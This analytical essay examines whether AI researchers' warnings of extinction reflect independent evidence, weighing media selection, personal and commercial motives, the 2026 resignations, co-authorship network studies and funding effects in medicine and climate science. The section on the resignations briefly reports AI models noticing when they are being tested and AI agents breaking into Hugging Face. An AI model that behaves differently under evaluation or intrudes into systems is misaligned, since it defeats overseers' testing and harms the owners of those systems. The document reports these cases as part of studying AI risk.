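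Vicsek and colleagues cite some studies of coverage since ChatGPT that found more emphasis on risks and one that found coverage still mostly positive. None of this research sorted experts by whether they feared extinction, so it can't show whether worried researchers get more than their share of attention. One could test this directly by grouping the 100 most cited AI researchers as of 2022 according to their stated views, then comparing how often newspapers quoted each group before and after the pause letter.

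Editors also choose which of a researcher's words to use, and occasionally attribute words to researchers who did not say them. In May 2023, the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else.

A single warning can now prompt the press to look for others. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of his posts had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented nine experts with similar warnings. An outlet could find nine such experts whether or not most of their colleagues agreed. Several of the nine had also spoken up in response to Coxon, so their statements were not separate events.

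The press also covered Coxon's critics. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning. Fortune (2026) quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" because he offered no specific evidence of negligence. Reporters had reason to cover both sides of the dispute, but little reason to quote researchers with no strong opinion about extinction.

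### Concern that stayed private

Selection can also make concern look rarer than it is. The Center for AI Safety introduced its statement by saying that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said it was a misconception that only "a handful of doomers" existed. The Associated Press (2023) reported that Hinton retired from Google to speak more freely. Fortune (2026) describes extinction from AI as a claim that was long outside "career-safe political speech".

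Much of this testimony comes from people who were worried and may overestimate how many colleagues secretly agree with them. But the AI Impacts surveys, whose respondents did not have to take a public position, give it some support, since the median was as high before the letters as after them. The letters may therefore have revealed more concern than they created. Fear of speaking openly has not disappeared, either. When akrolsmir (2026) copied the signatory list of *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it launched, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others probably worried about their jobs.

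Suppose that, in the earlier example, such pressure keeps three out of four concerned experts quiet, whether or not the risk is serious. Then 100 of the 1,000 speak up if it is serious, and 50 if it isn't. If a randomly chosen expert speaks up, the likelihood ratio is still 2. If the expert says nothing, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, compared with 0.75 for an expert known to be unconcerned. So if the pressure before 2023 was anything like this strong, most researchers' silence was very weak evidence that they saw no danger.

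Employers have also put pressure on people worried about other harms. Brownell writes that after Hinton left, some former colleagues were angry that he had not spoken up when the company's AI ethics researchers lost their jobs after publishing a paper on harms to marginalised groups. If we allow for researchers who hide a fear of extinction, we should also allow for researchers who kept quiet about discrimination. At a company whose chief executive signs warnings about AI, researchers who doubt them may now find it easier to say nothing.

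## Motives other than money

Hinton had no EA-linked grant when he left Google to warn about AI, but that doesn't mean he acted on the arguments alone. People may also raise alarms because they want attention, feel guilty about their work or go along with their friends. These motives cast doubt on the fourth premise of the convergence argument, that arguments and evidence explain researchers' agreement better than anything else. Each motive also predicts who would speak up and when, so we can compare those predictions with what happened.

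### Attention, importance, regret and loyalty

Wanting attention probably explains why some people keep giving interviews better than it explains why they became worried. Obscure researchers would gain the most attention by warning of catastrophe, but Hinton and Bengio had already won the Turing Award. Russell first tried his warning on mostly retired people in an art gallery, where it was unlikely to make him famous. The explanation fits Jacob Coxon better. He was little known when he resigned from Anthropic, and his announcement had over 115 million views within two days, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. But he could hardly have expected such a large audience, and researchers can also get attention by dismissing the danger, as LeCun does.

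Researchers may also like to think that their field matters, and the belief that AI could end the world makes their work seem more important. But LeCun and Sutton deserve as much credit for AI as Hinton does and don't share his fear, though Sutton also thinks AI is momentous. Few researchers in the London survey named existential risk as their main worry. So the wish to matter does not explain why some researchers fear a catastrophe and others don't, though it could lead both groups to overestimate how powerful AI will become.

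Regret cannot have originally caused the concern, because researchers have nothing to regret until they think their work is dangerous. Regret could make them exaggerate the danger afterwards, if warning people feels like making amends.

If loyalty shapes people's opinions, they should tend to agree with those they work with. This poorly explains the views of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who have been close colleagues for decades and disagree. Loyalty explains opinions better inside companies, where it can also encourage people to keep building. Coxon told Mills that staff at Anthropic sometimes seemed to feel "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped them justify pushing ahead.

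### Politics, hype and regulation

President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. If the warnings are politically motivated, they should cluster before elections and come mostly from one side.

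Coxon resigned two months before the American midterm elections, which fits the suggestion that the warnings were orchestrated for political ends, but the rest of the record fits it poorly. Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings in 2023, about eighteen months before the next national election. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. It also quotes Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate, calling for slower AI development. Timing alone doesn't show orchestration, which would take evidence such as messages or payments.

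When companies warn about AI, people usually suspect hype, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful, which might attract investors. If so, the businesses that gain most from AI should make the most alarming claims. Yet Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, called the predictions "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science", according to AFP's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid. Some founders also gave warnings long before they had much to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, and Sam Altman made a similar statement in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI.

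Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is harder to interpret. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) mentions "apocalyptic warnings" in the company's securities filing. But American companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic had reason to include these warnings whether or not its executives believed them. Meanwhile, Moskovitz, an early investor, was posting that Anthropic and AI in general were advancing too quickly for society to control, which seems an unlikely way to promote his shares.

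Émile Torres makes a different charge in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Many of the people who warn about AI also built or funded the companies that develop it. Tallinn, for example, was an early investor in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Torres compares such people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. If Torres is right, companies will use the danger to seek authority, or rules that suit them.

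AI companies have a mixed record on regulation. Altman and Musk backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, and AI companies asked for federal legislation. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on them. Anthropic has also promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models on the same terms as its own staff. This burdens Anthropic, but requiring it of everyone might burden competitors more. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it, which is sensible whether or not the companies are sincere.

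Even if every company exaggerated the risk, that would not explain why Russell was worried in 2013 or why Chinese academics wrote about superintelligence before their government did.

### Pressure to look away

Self-image can also make researchers less willing to worry about AI. Bengio writes that after reading Russell's book he still felt good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He had built his career and identity on bringing something useful to society, and it was painful to think that he might be contributing to something destructive. He believes people in that position tend to brush the thought aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. Besides his forecasts that advanced AI was far off, he could also reassure himself that nobody could design safeguards for systems that did not exist yet.

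Bengio's explanation of his earlier views is convenient for people who now agree with him, because it treats his past disagreement with them as a weakness. He also devised it to fit his own case, so the fact that it fits is weak evidence for it. But anyone who has spent decades on AI does have an incentive not to be alarmed about it.

Bengio also describes an emotional pull in the other direction. He often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild. Love for a child is a good reason to take a danger more seriously, but it could easily lead a worried grandfather to think the danger is more likely than the evidence suggests.

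People who speak out also risk their jobs and friendships, as Sutton's criticism of Bengio and Hinton and the anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest. But these risks depend on the date and the audience. By September 2026, 60% of American voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers", according to Hashim and colleagues. A researcher who warned of these dangers then could expect a hostile president but also a fairly friendly public, which Russell did not have in 2013.

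### The resignations of September 2026

When a speaker gives something up to make a statement, the sacrifice is evidence of sincerity if someone who did not believe the statement would have been less willing to give up the same thing. Three researchers who had left leading AI companies gave public warnings within about a week.

| Researcher | Previous job | Known cost of leaving | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
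| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, at Anthropic and earlier at OpenAI | Anthropic shares due two months later | Leaving the industry |
| Josh Engels | AGI safety team at Google DeepMind | A job he enjoyed; he also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI | METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Bilal Chughtai | AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind | His job | BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that offers training on AI |

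Coxon made the clearest financial sacrifice. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any shares. He would have received his at about the time the company raised more than $80 billion in the biggest share offering ever. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes that figure from a *New York Times* article. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he did keep his shares in OpenAI.

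The other two, Engels and Chughtai, appear to have given up less. IT Home's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026) reports that Engels called the chance of AI causing enormous harm within five years frighteningly high. He took another job in the same field. Chughtai had left in July, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026), but gave his warning only after Coxon's had spread worldwide.

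Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A company would be unlikely to choose that message as marketing two months before selling shares.

These warnings are therefore hard to dismiss as advertising, but they are much weaker evidence that the researchers reached their views independently. Many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists, according to a *New York Times* article that Torres cites. Legg was active on LessWrong, and before they co-founded DeepMind, he and Demis Hassabis spoke at a conference Yudkowsky had helped to start. Engels and Chughtai worked on safety teams, where they must have known the arguments well.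 Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he was further from the safety field, but he spent his three years in the industry at two companies whose founders had warned of extinction.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 people on a company's safety team feared a catastrophe before they joined, and would keep fearing it whether or not the danger was real. If one of them gives up a fortune to warn about it, that shows the fear is sincere. But the fear isn't evidence of the danger, because a member of the team was 90% likely to have it either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

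The warnings could still be informative if the researchers had seen something outsiders had not. Coxon said models now know when someone is testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Chughtai's main example was the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face and OpenAI had already analysed publicly. Readers can judge that incident for themselves, and the fact that it persuaded Chughtai is not further evidence of danger.

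Dan Selsam's warning is more surprising because he works on capabilities at OpenAI and has a professional stake in continuing. He wrote that he had worked for a "glorious renaissance future" his whole career and that it broke his heart to forgo it, but he thinks people will "lose everything in the end" if they keep growing models instead of engineering them. That stake makes his view better evidence than the same view from someone hired to work on AI risk, although he too works among people who know the arguments.

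### The same suspicions apply to sceptics

Each motive that could bias a worried researcher has a counterpart among sceptics. Apart from their commercial interests, LeCun and Ng have ridiculed the fear of extinction for years, and changing their minds now would be embarrassing. They may also want to feel good about their long careers in AI, so Bengio's account of looking away could apply to them. But people who have warned of disaster have staked their reputations too. Someone who has given up a job or a fortune for a belief may find it especially hard to admit a mistake, so a warning that required such a sacrifice can show that the speaker was sincere at the time but also make them less open-minded afterwards.

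Bengio asks people on both sides, including himself, to watch for this. He criticises both certainty about doom and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction.

Some explanations from motive explain nothing because they fit any behaviour. A critic might say that Coxon spoke out because he still owns shares in OpenAI, and alarm makes AI look powerful and valuable. If he had stayed silent, the same critic could have said that he was protecting his shares from a scare. If the shares make speech and silence equally likely, they explain neither. The critic would first have to decide whether alarm raises or lowers the share price, then check whether shareholders warn more or less often than other researchers. Treating a sceptic's arguments as denial and a sceptic's silence as fear has the same flaw.

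### Telling belief, bias and strategy apart

Sacks set a test of sincerity in advance. He told Amodei and Altman to slow down without waiting for new laws, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". If a company slowed down and lost customers or its lead as a result, that would be evidence of sincerity, but a refusal would not show insincerity. Coxon says that people in the companies see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. If he is right, sincere people would also refuse to slow down.

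Other observations would separate the possibilities better:

| | Belief that follows the evidence | Sincere but biased belief | Strategic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Match public ones | Match public ones | Often differ from public ones |
| Personal choices | Fit the stated belief, even at a cost | Fit the stated belief, even at a cost | Fit the speaker's interests |
| Unwelcome evidence | Changes the estimate | Rarely changes it | Matters only if it changes what is useful to say |

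People with the same belief can differ about what it is responsible to say. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction and that the conservative course was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher who sounds calmer in public than in private may be following Fermi's idea of caution rather than hiding something for gain.

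The first two rows cannot distinguish a well-founded belief from a biased one, so the resignations leave that question open. A better test is how people respond to unwelcome evidence. Worried researchers should have become at least slightly less worried when the AI Security Institute had found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, and sceptics slightly less confident when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July. People can usually explain away such results afterwards, so it would be fairer to ask Hinton and LeCun beforehand which results would change their estimates, and by how much.

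## Measuring independence through co-authorship and citation

A paper lists its authors and the work they drew on, and often the people and funders who helped them. These records make it possible to study dependence without relying on what researchers remember or admit. If scientists who warn about AI existential risk turned out to have worked much more closely with EA-funded authors than similar scientists who gave no warning, someone who knew only their contacts could have partly predicted their opinions. By Barnett's test, that would make those opinions less independent.

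Co-authors of a short paper have usually talked at length, so co-authorship is good evidence of contact. A citation shows only that an author knew of a work, and the author may have disliked it. Acknowledgements can reveal ties that grant lists miss. For example, in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Bengio declares funding from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and three of his co-authors declare funding from Open Philanthropy. The team also thanks people at a Centre for the Governance of AI meeting for early feedback.

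Researchers who combine results from many studies already use co-authorship maps to find studies that are not independent. *Enriching meta-analyses through scoping review, bibliometrics, and alternative impact metrics* (2023) cites evidence that findings from centralised groups, which share authors and methods, replicate less often than those from scattered teams. Citations can also show whether outsiders have checked a group's work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Ten papers is a small sample, but such checks are evidently not routine.

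### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who both study harm from AI. (Roytburg and Miller are computer scientists, not the journalist and the philosopher cited earlier.) They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". The search produced many false matches in a trial, so they had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

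Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms and as pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms. The two groups were almost equal in size, and about 9% of papers were mixed. They also labelled each author this way, based on all of that author's papers, and left out anyone with only one paper. The resulting network had 4,564 people.

Homophily, the share of collaborations that join people of the same group, was 83.1%. The separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) imply that about 47% of collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36% joined two ethics researchers and 17% crossed between the groups.

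Some homophily arises by chance. In a department of 90 chemists and ten physicists, most collaborations would join two chemists even if nobody chose collaborators by subject. For safety and ethics researchers, random pairing would give about 51%, going by the breakdown above. Roytburg and Miller therefore used two null models, which are randomised versions of a network that show what chance alone would produce. One kept every collaboration but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who the collaborators were. They ran each model 1,000 times, and in both cases chance could not plausibly explain the real figure.

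The separation is less clear-cut than one would expect from the 83.1% figure, because 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. The three published figures are consistent only if every collaboration is one of the three kinds above, so Roytburg and Miller must have left mixed authors out of the count or assigned each to a side. Leaving them out would remove many of the people who connect the groups.

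The abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels and 77.0% with rewired collaborations. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, as in most research networks, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

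The results for distance between researchers are also mixed. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the share was lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

The main limitation for the convergence argument is that the labels describe a paper's topic, not its funder. A university team with a government grant counts as safety if it writes about models that fail on unfamiliar data, and a team with an Open Philanthropy grant counts as ethics if it writes about bias. Roytburg and Miller think effective altruism has heavily influenced AI safety, but they did not record anyone's funding. Their 83.1% is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that the people who fear extinction belong to one donor-funded circle.

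The labels also depend on a disputed definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss the simple view that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety. On that view, most AI ethics would be safety research, and the gap would fall within one field.

People can also write about similar problems without working together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. The two sets have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. Some of the recent change may only mean that everyone uses the same AI writing tools, but co-authorship distance is clearly only a rough guide to how much researchers' ideas differ.

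### One community or a wider field

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, studied how people in AI safety come to share beliefs. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge, which grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They looked at four ways its members form and spread ideas: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

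Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted by other members. This student could hold the community's views for years without appearing in any co-authorship network.

The study is qualitative, so it can't show how many researchers became worried in this way. It also began with people these ideas had brought together, so it was bound to find that they shared ideas. Its most useful point for the convergence argument is that members of this community work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so warnings from three different institutions may all come from the same community.

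In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a much broader field, with few papers on extinction, partly because of how they searched. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which yielded 2,666 papers before screening. Someone who writes about robust image classifiers may never have thought of that work as AI safety.

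By contrast, *What holds AI safety together* used a hand-picked corpus and found that more than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Doctoral students in social science chose the 200 papers using sources such as LessWrong's list of its best posts and the recommended reading of Russell's centre at Berkeley. Papers that one community considers essential are likely to have connected authors. One reader objected that the MATS training programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers, many of them probably not on the list.

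Ahmed's community and the wider field consist largely of different people, so both can exist. But the wider field gives the convergence argument little support, because working to make classifiers more robust doesn't show that a researcher fears extinction.

### Studies that follow the money

No study appears to compare the co-authors or citations of EA-funded researchers with those of other researchers. The closest, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025), examines technology companies' funding, using the funding statements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies funded about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, and the company-funded papers cited other company-funded work slightly more than papers with other funding did. The counts are minimums because authors don't always name their funders.

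Someone could repeat this study with the names of EA-linked donors and, to be fair, the critics' funders. Gnewuch and colleagues cite earlier research in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, traces grants to research topics. Funding often didn't match the number of publications. Research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, attracted about 37 times as much attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. This is some evidence that researchers don't simply follow grants. But AI companies employ many interpretability researchers, and their salaries don't appear in a list of grants. The dataset also doesn't record what any of these researchers thought about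 extinction.

### A test for researchers who gave warnings

A direct test of the convergence argument would need to compare people who warned about existential risk with similar people who did not. It could work like this:

1. Choose researchers by a rule that ignores their opinions, such as the 500 most cited authors at leading machine-learning conferences in a given period.
2. Date each person's first public warning about AI existential risk. Whoever does this should not know who has worked with whom.
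3. Map all co-authorships before that date, and count the links from the person to the nearest author who already had an EA-linked grant. A direct co-author is one link away.
4. Do the same for a colleague of similar seniority, subject, country and number of co-authors who had given no warning by then.
5. Repeat the comparison on randomised networks to see how often chance produces an equally large difference.

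The fourth step matters because a famous researcher with hundreds of co-authors is only a few links from almost everybody, including grant recipients. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (2024) provides a precedent. It compared members of a CIFAR physics programme with similar scientists around the world and found more co-authorship within the programme.

In an invented network, Fay is the only funded author. Ana, Bruno, Clara and Daniel all gave their first warnings in the same year, and each has a matched colleague who gave none. Before that year, eight pairs had co-authored papers: Fay and Ana, Fay and Bruno, Ana and Clara, Bruno and Elena, Clara and Gustav, Elena and Hana, Elena and Ivo, and Hana and Daniel.

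| Gave a warning | Links to Fay | Matched colleague | Links to Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | Elena | 2 |
| Bruno | 1 | Gustav | 3 |
| Clara | 2 | Hana | 3 |
| Daniel | 4 | Ivo | 3 |
| Average | 2 | Average | 2.75 |

Those who gave warnings were on average 0.75 links closer to Fay. We can test whether this could be chance by keeping the network fixed and swapping the labels within pairs, as if Elena had given the warning instead of Ana. Four pairs allow 16 arrangements, and four of these produce a gap of at least 0.75 in the same direction. A gap this large would therefore occur by chance 25% of the time, so the result means very little. If 40 pairs showed the same pattern, fewer than one random arrangement in 1,000 would match it.

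The other null model changes the collaborations, for example by replacing the links between Fay and Ana and between Elena and Ivo with links between Fay and Ivo and between Ana and Elena. Everyone still has as many co-authors as before, but those who gave warnings are now an average of 3 links from Fay, and their colleagues an average of 2.75. A full test would make thousands of such changes.

The dates of the links also matter. If Daniel wrote a paper with Fay the year after his warning, wrongly counting it would widen the gap from 0.75 to 1.25 links. With real data, the same mistake would include collaborations that people began because they were already worried. Some of these people also received their first grants only after speaking out.

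Hinton and LeCun would be a good pair to compare. In 2015 they published a review of deep learning with Bengio, whose institute received an EA-linked grant two years later. If that grant counts as Bengio's, both were one co-authorship link from a funded author by 2023, so distance from funding can't explain why Hinton gave a warning and LeCun didn't. We can't generalize from one pair to all researchers, but this one shows how the test could produce evidence against the funding criticism.

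### Influence that leaves no record

Much of what could have influenced these researchers would not appear in the data. Bengio read Russell's book, but reading a book creates no co-authorship link, and Hinton gave his reasons in interviews, which have no reference lists. A researcher could also have read LessWrong for years and still be six links from every grant recipient.

Personal ties are also hard to trace. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field whose members often share offices, friends and partners as well as funders. (The outlet's own primary funder is Coefficient Giving.) The article quotes researchers who complain that the papers about "rogue" AI behaviour come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors". Co-authorship data could confirm that complaint, but it would not show which researchers talk informally. Many safety researchers also don't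 publish at the conferences that Roytburg and Miller studied. When David Krueger asked some of them why, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

Because of these gaps, a finding of no difference would make influence through co-authors less likely but would not prove independence. A large difference would be ambiguous too, because closeness can be a result of concern as well as a cause. Worried researchers may seek one another out, and donors look for people who already share their concern. Unfunded researchers can also influence funded ones.

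Interviews could fill some of the gaps by asking each researcher, and each matched colleague, what they had read about AI risk before the warning and whom they had discussed it with. But people forget, and those who changed their minds probably remember such conversations better than those who did not. Old emails and reading-group lists would be more reliable, if their owners agreed to share them.

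## What funding has done to research in other sciences

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI researchers with EA-linked grants reach different conclusions from those without them. Researchers have made this kind of comparison in medicine for decades, and they often find a funding effect, a systematic link between who funds research and its conclusions or topics.

### Drugs, medical devices and passive smoking

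*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the review, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

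Sponsored studies did no worse on standard measures of quality and did better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because companies may pay for trials only when a drug already looks promising. But this doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often. Cochrane concluded that the usual quality checks were missing a real bias.

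Not every study finds this effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found a link and six did not. A newer paper, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials may not be typical, since doctors have more reason to cite a trial of a treatment that works.

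The effect was far larger for tobacco. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. The assessors who rated the articles' quality did not know who had written them. Of the 31 reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After Barnes and Bero allowed for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of that conclusion were 88 times as high for reviews by people with industry ties. The estimate is very imprecise, with a range from 16 to 477, but even the low end is a very large effect.

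A funding effect alone can't show which side is wrong. The same percentages would have appeared if passive smoking were harmless and something had misled the other 75 reviewers. We know from separate evidence about smoke and disease that the industry's reviewers were wrong.

### Why the charge fails in climate science

Some critics say grants produce the scientific consensus on global warming. The atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen made a version of this argument in *Climate Science* (2008). The suspicion is reasonable to start with, because scientists who study a danger benefit when governments take it seriously.

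But climate scientists work for many governments, universities and companies, which do not all want the same answer. In 2025, for example, the US government proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, and relied on a report by five contrarians the energy secretary had picked, according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*. The National Academies usually advise at the government's request, but this time they paid for their own review (Society of Environmental Journalists' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science*). They concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute.

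This review did not reach the conclusion the administration wanted, which is evidence that climate scientists don't simply tell governments what they want to hear. The evidence is imperfect because scientists also had a financial reason to defend their field. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* reports that the administration wanted to cut billions of dollars from climate research.

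Physical measurements are harder to explain by funding. Seawater is rich in radiocarbon, a radioactive form of carbon, while fossil fuels contain none. The research group Berkeley Earth explains that the extra carbon dioxide in the air matches fossil fuels, so it did not come from the oceans. Sunspot records don't match the rise in temperature, and satellites show that the sun's brightness changes very little. A donor could pay someone to misreport one of these measurements, but making them all agree would be much harder.

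Climate scientists have also made predictions that came true, including some who worked for an oil company. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares 16 projections that Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Ten were consistent with those temperatures. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in independent models. Yet in 2000 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions".

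Exxon would have gained from a good scientific case against warming, and its own scientists did not supply one. But Exxon's staff worked with academics on 11 of the 12 projections for which they built or ran the models, so the later temperatures are better evidence than the agreement between Exxon and the universities. Supran and colleagues have interests too, since they received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund and two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can compare Exxon's old graphs with the temperature record.

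The physicist Richard Muller founded Berkeley Earth with his daughter Elizabeth in 2010 to examine climate sceptics' objections, some of which he shared. One of its donors was the Charles Koch Foundation, which has a history of backing groups that deny climate change, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong*. The foundation's *Foundation Statement on Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature Project* (2017) says that recipients have full control over their findings.

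To check whether growing cities had distorted the temperature record, Muller's team repeated the analysis with rural weather stations alone. Their full analysis used nearly all the available stations, while earlier groups had used fewer than a fifth. They also analysed good and poor stations separately, and automated the data handling so that nobody could adjust the data by hand. The warming remained after these checks. Muller (2012) reported in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* that land temperatures had risen by about 1.4°C in 250 years and that humans were "almost entirely the cause".

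Muller's claim about the cause of the warming is less secure than his claim that temperatures rose, because it relies on how closely temperature follows carbon dioxide, and Berkeley Earth accepts that a close match is not proof. The donors' interests were also more mixed than the Koch name suggests. Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support* page lists a fund created by Bill Gates, the US Department of Energy and the foundation of a natural gas association. Gas companies don't necessarily want to disprove warming, since gas competes with coal and Berkeley Earth promotes gas as a temporary replacement for coal. Still, Muller's tests could have shown that the sceptics were right. He also continued to doubt other claims, such as the link between warming and Hurricane Katrina, so he had not simply changed sides.

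Agreement on human-caused warming therefore meets Miller's conditions for a consensus that counts as evidence much better than opinion about AI existential risk does.

### A funder who changes nobody's mind

Money can bias a field even if it never influences any researcher's judgment. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged these drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and others judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look better.

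Companies funded researchers who already used the quicker method. Morganroth, an early enthusiast, held the same views before and after he took the companies' money. Another early enthusiast, Winkle, lost his contracts after he noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects. The funded researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on official advisory panels, and their method became the standard one. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

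To check that this could happen without any corruption, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 honest researchers:

1. Patients do well 50% of the time without a drug and 45% of the time with it, but the researchers don't know this.
2. Each researcher has a slightly different method, which can make the drug look better or worse than it is.
3. In each round, researchers test whichever option they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.
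4. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough.
5. From time to time a researcher leaves. The replacement learns a method from someone still in the field, most likely from one of those who run the most trials.

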